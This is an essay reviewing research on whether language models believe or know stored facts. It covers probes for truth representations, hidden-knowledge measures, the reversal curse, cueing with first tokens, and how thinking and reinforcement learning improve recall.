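Economists can find out what a person believes by offering her bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that this works on language models, which can't collect their winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can inspect and change any number inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal representation of truth that the model uses to tag sentences as true or false and relies on when generating text. They set four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

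**Accuracy** requires the tags to be mostly right about facts the model ought to have learned. Researchers test this on undisputed sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France". The weakness of this test is that truth in such sentences correlates with many other properties, such as being easy to check online. Azaria and Mitchell's probes separated true from false statements with over 80% accuracy on one set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not".

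**Coherence** requires the tags to be consistent with each other. If a model tags "Paris is in France" as true, it should tag "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its tag. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model should not tag both answers as true. Coherence alone is not enough, because a tag for "most Westerners believe this" could be nearly as coherent as a tag for truth.

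A claim can also seem secure when tested alone but much less secure when combined with other claims. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that strongly supports "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. They measured how often a model's support for a claim stayed above a threshold when they combined the claim with other statements the model did not reject. Across 12 models, the typical score was 0.88 for the locations of cities but only 0.71 for what medicines treat. When they challenged the models in conversation, the less stable beliefs changed more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, even after matching claims by the model's initial support.

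**Uniformity** requires that the same way of reading the tags work across subjects. A probe that works for cities should also work for plants and numbers, because researchers most want to use it where they don't already know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity: even for cities, positive and negated statements seemed to need different readings. They treat the condition as partly practical. A model might track truth piecemeal, in a way nobody could read systematically. It would then have beliefs in a sense, but no single representation of them.

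**Use** requires the model to rely on the tags when it produces text. A researcher can test this by changing the model's tag for "Paris is in France" from true to false and checking whether the model becomes less likely to call the sentence true. What the model does with a belief also depends on its goal. True beliefs would be as useful to a model that aims to deceive people as to one that aims to inform them.

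*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, July 2026) tested all four conditions. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing the tags reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate, and probes found a consistent direction for truth across subjects when trained on varied data. These results give decent support to the idea that language models have something belief-like, but they don't show that a model believes any particular fact it has stored.

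To check the Boardwalk fact in this way, a researcher would give the model the sentence "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" and read the tag. Because that sentence contains both names, this is closer to a recognition test than to a recall test, and people can pass one and fail the other. The tag might read "true" every time while the model still answered the user's question about the club with the Stone Roses, because nothing in that question prompted the model to retrieve Oasis. Anyone building a lie detector needs a working criterion of belief that allows for a model recognising a fact as true but failing to recall it when asked.

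The table applies each view to the model that can recall the Boardwalk when given Oasis, but can't recall Oasis when given the Boardwalk. We assume the model has stored the link and doesn't have to infer it.

| View | Does the model believe that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | On which prompts? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi's distinction | Yes, if a stored link is a belief | All | The link already exists and only needs retrieving |
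| Representationalism | Probably | All, including those it fails | The link stays in the parameters, and the model can deploy it |
| Representationalism as Frise develops it | Only while it is retrieving the fact | Those that name Oasis | What lies in storage is not yet a belief |
| Clark and Chalmers's conditions | Doubtful | They support it only where the prompt names Oasis | The model endorses the fact, but has ready access from one end only |
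| Dispositionalism (behaviour and inference only) | In between | The same verdict on all | It has part of the usual pattern |
| Dennett's interpretationism | Roughly, and perhaps there is no exact answer | The same verdict on all | The belief predicts its answers about Oasis but not about the club |
| Elga and Rayo | It has the information for one task and lacks it for the other | Has it given the band, lacks it given the club | Access depends on the task |
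| Herrmann and Levinstein | To some degree, if the internal tag reads "true" | The tag is for the whole sentence; use may fail where only the club appears | The model may recognise the fact without using it |

### The encyclopedia and the forgotten name

Storing a fact is not enough for knowing it. An encyclopedia may contain a sentence about Oasis and the Boardwalk, but nobody thinks the book knows anything about music. Representationalists can explain this by saying that the book doesn't use the sentence to draw conclusions or make plans. The same sentence may count as a belief if it is connected to something that does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss programs that use a language model to run characters in a simulated town. Each character has a file of written observations, and the program feeds the important ones back into the language model when it plans the character's day. One character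 had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and went round inviting everyone in town. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most theories of belief, the sentences in the character's file are good candidates for its beliefs. The file would have no beliefs on its own, just as Otto's notebook has none when it is separated from him.

A search engine is a harder case, because it does produce the sentence on request. But it will also produce a page that places the gig somewhere else, and the conflict doesn't affect what it does next. A language model can usually state a fact in its own words, combine it with others and reject statements that contradict it. So the encyclopedia objection defeats the claim that storage alone is enough, but it doesn't show that a model fails to know what it has stored. We also have to look at what the model does with the fact, and it does only some of what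 a believer would do with the Boardwalk fact.

The opposite proposal, that people know only what they can produce on demand, implies that the man at the party didn't know Jethro's name at eight o'clock but knew it at five past, when it came back to him, although nobody had told him anything in between. A puzzle from Elga and Rayo raises the same problem. The task is to find an English word that ends in "mt". Many people have to think for a while before they find "dreamt", yet they knew all along that it is a word and how to spell it. If someone had announced the answer, they might have said they knew that already.

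A defender of access who says the man knows the name because he could produce it under suitable conditions has to specify those conditions. Allowing any cue would mean that he knows everything he has stored, while allowing none would mean that he stops knowing the name whenever his mind goes blank. Clark and Chalmers's requirement of ready access has the same weakness, since Inga can also forget the address of a museum. I see no way to draw the line without considering why one is asking. His host, who wants an introduction, needs the name now, whereas a doctor testing him for dementia would be reassured if he recalled it after five minutes.

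### What a task-relative answer gains and costs

Elga and Rayo's approach is more informative about the Boardwalk model than a verdict of "knows" or "doesn't know", because it identifies which questions the model will get wrong, and so what a developer has to fix. It also lets us compare a model with a person without first deciding whether they think in the same way. Elga and Rayo imagine a bar full of aliens with very different brains, and point out that two of the drinkers could still have the same information for the same purpose. The same could be true of Jack and the model, and we can say so without settling whether the model has a mind.

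The table describes the failure but doesn't explain it. Elga and Rayo deliberately leave open what in the brain, or in the program, links a piece of information to a task. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes their approach from another explanation of limited access. The difference could matter to an engineer, because a model that holds separate bodies of information for different tasks may need a different repair from one that holds a single body of information and processes it badly. A tester also can't fill in the table's rows for prompts that nobody has tried.

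The other drawback is that people often want one answer. Suppose a model correctly lists a dangerous interaction when asked what to avoid with a certain drug, but tells a nurse that the same two drugs are safe together. Her lawyer asks whether the model knew. A court may be exasperated by the accurate answer, which is that the model knew for one purpose but not for another. But that answer does direct attention to the task the nurse gave the model, where the information was missing.

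It might also give the developer an excuse. With enough rows, the developer can always find one that describes the situation so narrowly that the model's wrong answer means it had no access to the fact. Elga and Rayo partly guard against this by requiring rows broad enough to describe systematically what someone can do. "Asked whether two drugs are safe together" is a reasonable row, but "asked by that nurse on that Tuesday" is too narrow.

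## How much do models store that they fail to recall?

The Boardwalk example shows that a model can store a fact and fail to recall it, but not how often this happens. Some researchers have tried to measure this by checking whether a model's activations favour the right answer more strongly than its output does. Others ask about the same fact in several ways and count how often the model succeeds one way and fails another. Both groups report large gaps between what models store and what they recall, but they use different units, and each method can overstate the gap.

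### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, treat knowing an answer as a matter of ranking it above wrong ones. They collect many candidate answers to a question and pair each right answer with each wrong one. Some scoring method then gives every candidate a number, and the model's knowledge of the answer, K, is the share of pairs that come out in the right order:

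K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

Suppose the question is which record label released Happy Mondays' first album, and there are five candidate answers. Two are right ("Factory" and "Factory Records", which are the same label) and three are wrong. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The scores below are invented.

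| Candidate | Right? | Output probability | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation Records | No | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Factory Records | Yes | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Factory | Yes | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Rough Trade | No | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Mute | No | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Output probability ranks both right answers above Rough Trade and Mute but below Creation Records. Four of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer are therefore in the right order, so K is about 0.67. The probe ranks both right answers above all three wrong ones, so its K is 1. Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge. Here it is 0.33, or 50% relative to the K of 0.67.

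Knowledge counts as hidden only if it shows up better in the model's activations than in any score based on its output. Gekhman and colleagues tried three such scores: the probability of the model writing the whole answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of the model saying yes when shown a candidate answer and asked whether it was correct. The third score did best in every comparison.

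The researchers tested three fairly small models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on about 1,700 questions about who is married to whom, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. If the dataset's correct answer was not among the 1,000, the researchers added it. They trained the probe on separate questions about other people and things, so that it could not simply learn the answers.

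The probe beat the best output score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, with 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller test with 200 answers per question, the larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 12.5%. Because these gaps are relative, a 40% gap means something like K rising from 0.50 to 0.70, not that the model hides 40% of its facts.

Llama's gap was small mainly because Llama was good at checking answers. The gap was considerably larger when measured against the probability of Llama writing the answer. So Llama could often report that a suggested answer was right, even if it was unlikely to come up with that answer itself.

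One test question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 tries. Ranking the candidate answers by how likely Gemma was to write them put three of the eight pairs in the right order. Asking Gemma to check each candidate raised this to five, and the probe ordered all eight correctly.

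Other questions showed the same pattern as the Volvo question. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Luck could explain some of these cases. If a model had produced only ten different wrong answers, a probe that ranked at random would put the correct answer first in one question out of eleven. That would happen far less often if the model had produced hundreds of different wrong answers.

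Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy modestly. The models answered 21.2% of questions correctly on average when they took the most likely token at each step, and 23.7% when the probe chose among the 1,000 sampled answers. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, so missing answers reduced accuracy by more than the probe raised it.

### Is the knowledge really hidden from the output?

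Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from some premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time, so it was right half the time. Yet when a valid and an invalid conclusion were picked at random, the valid one had the higher score for yes 89% of the time. An internal probe raised that to 96%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe added less than one percentage point.

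The small model could tell the conclusions apart fairly well, but its cut-off between yes and no was in the wrong place. Moving the cut-off, which didn't require looking at the activations, raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

This shows that the gap can almost disappear when the task is logic rather than recall. It does not explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the candidates. Moving a cut-off would not change K, which already gave the output scores full credit for ranking well.

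Villuri and colleagues' other, more serious objection is that when models wrote their own answers, ten surface features of the text predicted whether an answer was right at least as well as a probe did. Gekhman and colleagues had checked for something similar on a balanced set of right and wrong answers. Classifiers that had only the text did no better than chance, while the probe was right 64% of the time. That is good evidence that the probe found something in the activations, though the probe is not very accurate.

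A probe may also pick up how hard a question is rather than whether the model knows the answer. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that probes could usually predict whether a model would answer correctly about as well from another model's activations as from the model's own. The model's own activations had a modest advantage of about 5% on factual questions where the two models disagreed. K is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares answers to the same question.

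### Looking further down the list

A cheaper measure needs neither a probe nor a thousand answers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, propose Hits@k, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It is the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the k tokens that the model rates most likely:

Hits@k = (questions with the right answer among the top k tokens) ÷ (all questions)

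For example, a model asked for the capital of Washington state may answer "Seattle" while also giving "Olympia" a high probability. This would count as a failure under Hits@1 but a success under Hits@5, provided "Olympia" is among the model's five most probable answers.

The paper reports that Llama 3 8B scores 17.2% on Hits@1 and 57.9% on Hits@5 for general-knowledge questions drawn from Wikipedia. Its detailed results give lower Hits@5 figures, between 37% and 48% depending on how well known the subject is. Hits@100 reaches 90.5% for the best-known subjects.

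The model may have stored fewer than 90% of the answers. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive letters with the right answer, so "West" is a hit for "Manchester". And a model that has stored only that the answer is an English city may well have Manchester somewhere in its top hundred, as one of many reasonable guesses.

One of Tao and colleagues' own experiments suggests how much Hits@100 overcounts. Their prompt told models to say "unsure" if they didn't know the answer, and Llama 3 8B often did. When the researchers removed "unsure" and similar tokens and made the model continue from its next choice, its accuracy on the best-known subjects rose from 9.8% to 13.6%. Llama 3 70B gained the most, rising from 11.2% to 23.0%. Some right answers were ranked just below "unsure", but far fewer than the Hits@100 scores would imply. In those cases the prompt's invitation to be cautious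 contributed to the failure, so they are not purely failures of recall.

Hits@k can also miss facts. If a model produces the answer only when it is given the right article, the answer may rank far down the list when the model has only the question.

### Testing the same fact in several ways

Calderon and colleagues use only what models write, so they could test models such as GPT-5, whose parameters are not public. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

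In one storage test, the model continues the Wikipedia article from the words "along with bassist". In the other, it reads the same passage and answers a question asking for the bassist's name. Four more questions, without the article, test whether the model knows the fact. Two name the band and ask for the bassist, and the other two do the reverse. Each pair has one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in a more conversational style.

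Each model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either storage test, and as known only if it passes all four of the other questions. Asking those four questions both with and without thinking gives five possible profiles for each fact. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for five of the 13 models.

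| Model | Not stored and not known | Stored, but not known even with thinking | Stored, and known only with thinking | Stored, and known without thinking | Known with thinking, but apparently not stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
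| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the last column, the model may have worked out the answer from other facts, or the storage tests may have missed something it had stored.

Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. Even for GPT-5.2, recall failures accounted for more than 70% of the facts it failed to produce. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may well do better.

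The 95–98% figure applies to facts that Calderon and colleagues chose because models were likely to have stored them, so that even small models would have something to recall. The figure would presumably be much lower for obscure facts, such as those in a parish council's minutes.

Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model bigger improves storage more than recall. As the Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share stored but not recalled rose. But a model that stores more facts also has more facts it can fail to recall. If we count only the facts each model had stored, recall improved a great deal too. Dividing the table's figures by the share of facts stored gives a recall rate without thinking of about 6% for the smallest model and 47% for the largest.

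### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models were much worse at recalling rare facts than at storing them. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. When it answered without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

Page visits are only a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in training. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted appearances directly by using OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. For facts about subjects whose names occurred only once in that data, probes separated right from wrong with a score of 84%, while the models' answers scored 54%. The two scores come from different kinds of test, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gap between storage and recall. They do support the view that models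 often store rare facts they can't readily recall.

The Boardwalk problem was also common. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it was reversed. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions. Whether a question used Wikipedia's wording or conversational wording made no significant difference for any model.

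The disadvantage on reversed questions disappeared when the models only had to choose from four answers. Nine models did better on the reversed multiple-choice questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the link in both directions and could recognise the answer but not produce it.

That is plausible, but success on a multiple-choice question is weak evidence that a model has stored the fact, because these questions can be easy for other reasons. One reversed question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the four options. A model that has never heard of Paterson can rule it out. Ye and colleagues' results give some idea of how far such reasoning can go. They collected questions about events after OLMo 2's release and kept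 only those that no model in the family ever answered correctly without options. With options, the largest model still got about 44% of them right.

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points for reversed questions and 12 for direct ones. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but failed to recall without it. It recovered fewer than 20% of the facts they had apparently not stored, which suggests that thinking mostly helps a model recall stored facts rather than guess.

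### Does WikiProfile exaggerate the gap?

The storage tests could count some facts that a model has only inferred, because the passages average 116 words, which is enough for a good reader to guess a lot. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, and they seem to have mostly succeeded, since Gemma 3 1B, a weak model, read the same passages and passed a storage test for only 14% of the facts. A stronger model would guess better. One could measure how much better by giving it similar passages about events after its training, where any success must come from inference.

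A bigger problem is that WikiProfile counts a fact as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four other questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question about a fact, with or without the article and in either direction, and that its results on different questions are independent. It will pass at least one of the two storage tests 99% of the time and all four of the other questions 66% of the time. WikiProfile would then classify about a third of the facts as ones the model can't recall, even though every question is equally hard for it.

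In real results, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next, which makes the artificial gap smaller. Reversed questions are also harder. But the rule still makes a large difference. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed on about 17% of its stored facts when asked in the article's direction and 26% when asked in reverse. Requiring success in both directions raises the failures to about 35%. Calderon and colleagues' main conclusions held with other pass marks, including 99%, but changing the pass mark doesn't remove the imbalance between "either" and "all".

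A strict rule is useful for judging whether a model is safe to rely on, because a nurse may ask about two drugs in either order and needs a correct answer each way. It is less suitable for estimating how often a user will run into a recall failure, because a user normally asks one question.

The measures can also give different results for a single fact. The model that gave "Oasis" a probability of 0.15 on the Boardwalk question ranked it behind two wrong answers. Hits@5 would count the fact as stored. WikiProfile would too, if the model could complete the article about Oasis, but it would also record a recall failure. Gekhman and colleagues' method would find hidden knowledge only if a probe ranked Oasis higher than the output scores did. If the activations also favoured the Stone Roses when the model was asked about the club, the method would find none, even if the model could complete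 the article.

The most useful figures for someone using a model are probably those for one direction at a time with thinking switched on. Adding the gains from thinking to GPT-5's earlier results gives failures on about 5% of its stored facts when it is asked in the article's direction and 7% when asked in reverse. Failures are more common for rare facts. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro, but requiring correct answers to all four questions, gives failures on about 4% of the popular facts it had stored and 17% of the rare ones.

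## What makes a stored fact retrievable?

It is hard to find out why a real model fails to report a fact it has stored, because outsiders rarely know how the training text worded that fact. In September 2023, two groups of researchers avoided this problem by inventing the facts, so they knew every sentence about them in the training text.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on short statements about fictional people. Some statements gave the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others gave the name first. There were 30 facts of each kind, each written in 30 wordings that kept the same order. For facts learned description first, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts learned name first, it scored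 50% in the order it had learned and zero in reverse.

When the model had learned a fact with the name first and was then given the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability, on average, than the name of another invented person. Looking further down its list of likely tokens would therefore not have helped. Models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so they could do the logic, but training on the statement had not enabled them to recall the name from the description.

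Something similar seems to happen with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of celebrities, but when given the parent's name it could name the child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. OpenAI may also have trained it not to give out information about private individuals, in which case it withheld some answers it could have retrieved. But earlier models without such training had the same trouble.

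The likely cause is that training adjusts the parameters to better predict each next token. Training on a sentence that begins with Uriah Hawthorne and ends with *Abyssal Melodies* helps the model predict the work from the composer, but the model never has to predict the composer from the work. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on facts in one order fills in the part of a weight matrix for that direction and leaves the part for the reverse direction at zero.

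Some other training methods hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in, which makes reversed questions easier to answer. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this works only if the model has to predict the name during training. Even then, the model seems to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries.

A model may sometimes fail to retrieve a stored fact because training never created the link that the question requires. If the training data states a fact only as "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk", the model may have a link from the band to the club but none from the club to the band. The fact is still stored, but fixing the failure would require adding a second link. A missing link would also fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that models do well on reversed multiple-choice questions, because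 the option "Oasis" lets the model start from the band and follow the forward link to the club. Thinking could work the same way if the model lists Manchester bands and checks where each played its first gig.

### Facts stored with the wrong cue

A model can also fail on questions that follow the original order. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's date of birth, home town, university, subject, employer and place of work. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, such as which company Anya Briar Forger worked for, and tested them on the other half.

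Models trained on one version of each biography could reproduce it, predicting the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. But they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. They did best on dates of birth (33%), which always came straight after the name. Bigger models and longer training did not solve the problem, but giving each person five biographies with different wording and sentence order raised accuracy to 96.6%.

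To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each detail from the model's activations at different points in the biography. If the model had read only one version, a probe could rarely predict the employer until just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT worked at Meta". A question that gives only Anya's name leaves out most of that cue. If the model had read five shuffled versions, a probe could predict the employer as soon as the model had read the person's name.

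Tulving and Thomson found something similar with "whisky" and "water", where the best cue for a word was the one people had stored with it. For a language model, that cue depends partly on the order of the training text.

Whether a model can retrieve a fact also depends on the other text in its training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several biographies for only some of the people, the models also answered more questions correctly about everyone else. When they mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, with only one biography per person. A model can evidently learn a general way of storing details under a person's name.

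The training data of real models describes famous people in many wordings and obscure people in few, which probably helps explain why the models often store rare facts that they can't recall. But Berglund and colleagues' 30 wordings didn't help with reversed questions, because none of them changed the order of name and description.

### Supplying the first token

Nobody knows which cue would work for a fact that a model picked up from ordinary text. In October 2026, Sok and colleagues tried a very small cue, the first token of the right answer. Suppose a tester asks a model which band released the album *Pills 'n' Thrills and Bellyaches*, and it says the Stone Roses. The right answer is Happy Mondays. The tester puts the first token, "Happy", at the start of the model's reply as if the model had written it, then lets the model continue with the most likely token at each step. Another language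 model then marks the whole answer.

The tests covered 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters and used three sets of English questions, excluding those with single-token answers. Giving a model the correct first token fixed between 22% and 49% of its errors, and at least 40% for all but the three weakest models. It also made some right answers wrong, but every model gained more than three times as many correct answers as it lost. A random first token made every model less accurate, and a plausible but wrong one did the same to Llama 3.1.

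The first token matters so much because it commits the model to an answer at the point where it is usually least certain. For Llama 3.1 8B, supplying only the first token of the correct answer fixed more errors than all longer beginnings combined. This worked best when the model already ranked that token highly, fixing about 66% of errors where the token had been its second to fifth choice and 30% where it had ranked below the top thousand.

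Sok and colleagues then checked whether the models could reach the same answers without a cue. They let two models think and answer each question 16 times, and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. Llama 3.1 8B solved 77% of the questions where the cue had corrected its error, and the 70-billion-parameter version solved 62%.

Those figures are less impressive than they seem. With thinking, 16 tries also solved 59% and 47% of *all* the two models' errors, so the overlap is real but not enormous. A model that names a different European capital on each try will also sometimes name the right one without having stored anything about the question.

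### Could the model guess Paris from "P"?

The first letters of the correct answer can give the rest away, as "Oa" might for Oasis. Sok and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P can guess Paris.

The objection is weakest when the right start was already among the model's likely candidates, as it was for about two-fifths of the two Llama models' errors. In those cases, the cue only picks out an option that was already likely. For the remaining errors, Sok and colleagues designed what they call a crossed-cue control.

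They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a place or a person. For example, one question might ask who hosted the Olympics in 1900 (Paris) and the other who hosted them in 1908 (London). The model answered each question twice, once starting with "P" and once with "L". Each start was right for one question and wrong for the other, which cancelled out any tendency to continue a particular token confidently whatever the question. They also compared starts to which the model gave similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7. If the cue only narrows the options, the model should continue both starts with similar confidence.

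The four models tested assigned higher confidence to the continuation after the right start in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. They changed their original answers about as often after the wrong start as after the right one, so a changed answer did not indicate which start was right. But choosing the continuation with higher confidence recovered between a third and two-thirds of the accuracy that the right cue gave.

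So the models had some information about the particular question, beyond the type of answer and how likely each start was. But the effect is modest. A model would produce these results if it recognised the right start in only 20% to 33% of cases and guessed at random in the rest.

The information need not be the fact itself, either. Suppose a model has learned only that the Boardwalk was in Manchester. Asked which band played its first gig there, it may continue "Oa" to "Oasis" confidently but continue "Radio" less confidently, because Radiohead came from near Oxford. Both answers are bands, so matching answers by type wouldn't stop the model from favouring the right start based on where each band came from. Sok and colleagues sorted answers into only seven broad types for the main test. With finer types, such as city or country, Llama 3.1 8B still favoured the right starts in 69% of pairs,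 compared with 72% with the broad types. That makes the guessing explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A model rarely finds the right way to start an answer on its own, even when it can recognise it. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B begin its answer to each question in 36 ways, one for each letter and digit. At least one of the 36 answers was right for 64% of questions, but selecting among them by the model's own probabilities raised accuracy only from 50% to 52%.

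On questions where the model had originally begun with the wrong letter or digit, it was more confident when continuing from the right one than from a typical alternative 83% of the time, but more confident than when continuing from its own wrong choice only 40% of the time. For example, a model may well favour Oasis, the right answer, over Radiohead and still answer the Stone Roses.

### Why thinking helps with simple questions

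It is less obvious why thinking should help a model answer a one-step question, such as who the tenth king of Nepal was, than a question that needs several steps. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this with three models that can answer with thinking switched on or off. The researchers drew up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions. Thinking consistently increased the share of questions that a model got right at least once, and nearly doubled that share for one model on one set of questions. Most of the questions needed only one step, and the study found no evidence that the more complex ones benefited more.

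Thinking may help because it gives the model more computation before it has to answer, since it computes a new set of activations for every token. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Although this filler contains no relevant information, accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into its thinking mode does not fully explain the benefit. On one set, performance declined once the filler grew beyond about 2,000 tokens.

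The other possible reason is that the model reminds itself of related facts. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's thinking and removed any that repeated the question or directly gave the answer. They then switched thinking off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length, so their content must have helped.

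For example, when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, Gemini named the wrong man. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It still answered correctly when researchers deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave it the rest of the list. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

It isn't clear whether related facts or extra computation matters more. Gekhman and colleagues credit related facts with most of the benefit, but they looked mainly at whether any of many tries succeeds. On a single try, real thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets, only slightly above the meaningless filler. Someone who asks a question once may therefore get most of the benefit from the extra computation.

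Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently when they thought. This is evidence against another explanation, that thinking helps just by making a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is right by luck.

The facts a model writes while thinking can help it retrieve an answer, but false ones can lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts that Gemini wrote while thinking. On one set of questions, 41.4% of final answers were right when all of those facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

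Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts were still more often wrong, but the difference was much smaller. This comparison doesn't quite prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because the researchers did not insert them, and an attempt that starts badly might produce both. Still, keeping only the attempts whose facts had passed the check raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second.

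### Training a model to recall

Developers can also train a model to recall facts better without teaching it those facts. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward for each correct answer and becomes more likely to produce answers of that kind. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters this way, requiring them to answer without thinking first. The researchers removed any test question about the same fact as a training question.

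Accuracy rose by about 27% on average, relative to where it started. On questions that people had typed into Google, Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46%. Training it instead to copy the right answers to the same training questions left it at 29%, so the model trained with rewards had probably learned more than the expected style of answer. But none of the models improved meaningfully on SimpleQA, a harder set. They started out right only about 4% of the time on it, which gave them few rewards to learn from.

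Before the training, Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each test question from each model. They then looked at the Google questions that each model had originally got wrong. When the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, the trained model got about half of those questions right. When it had never appeared, the trained model still got 6% to 13% right. Some of these answers may have been rare rather than out of reach, because an answer that a model gives 1% of the time will be missing from 128 tries more than a quarter of the time. With 256 tries, the untrained models nearly caught up with the trained ones, so the training had mostly raised the probability of answers that the models could already give.

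The most useful training questions were those the model had not answered correctly in its first 128 tries. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the improvement from training on all the data. Training on questions that the model usually got right produced only 31%, presumably because it had little left to learn from them. Correct answers to the hard questions occasionally turned up during training, and the rewards then made them more common.

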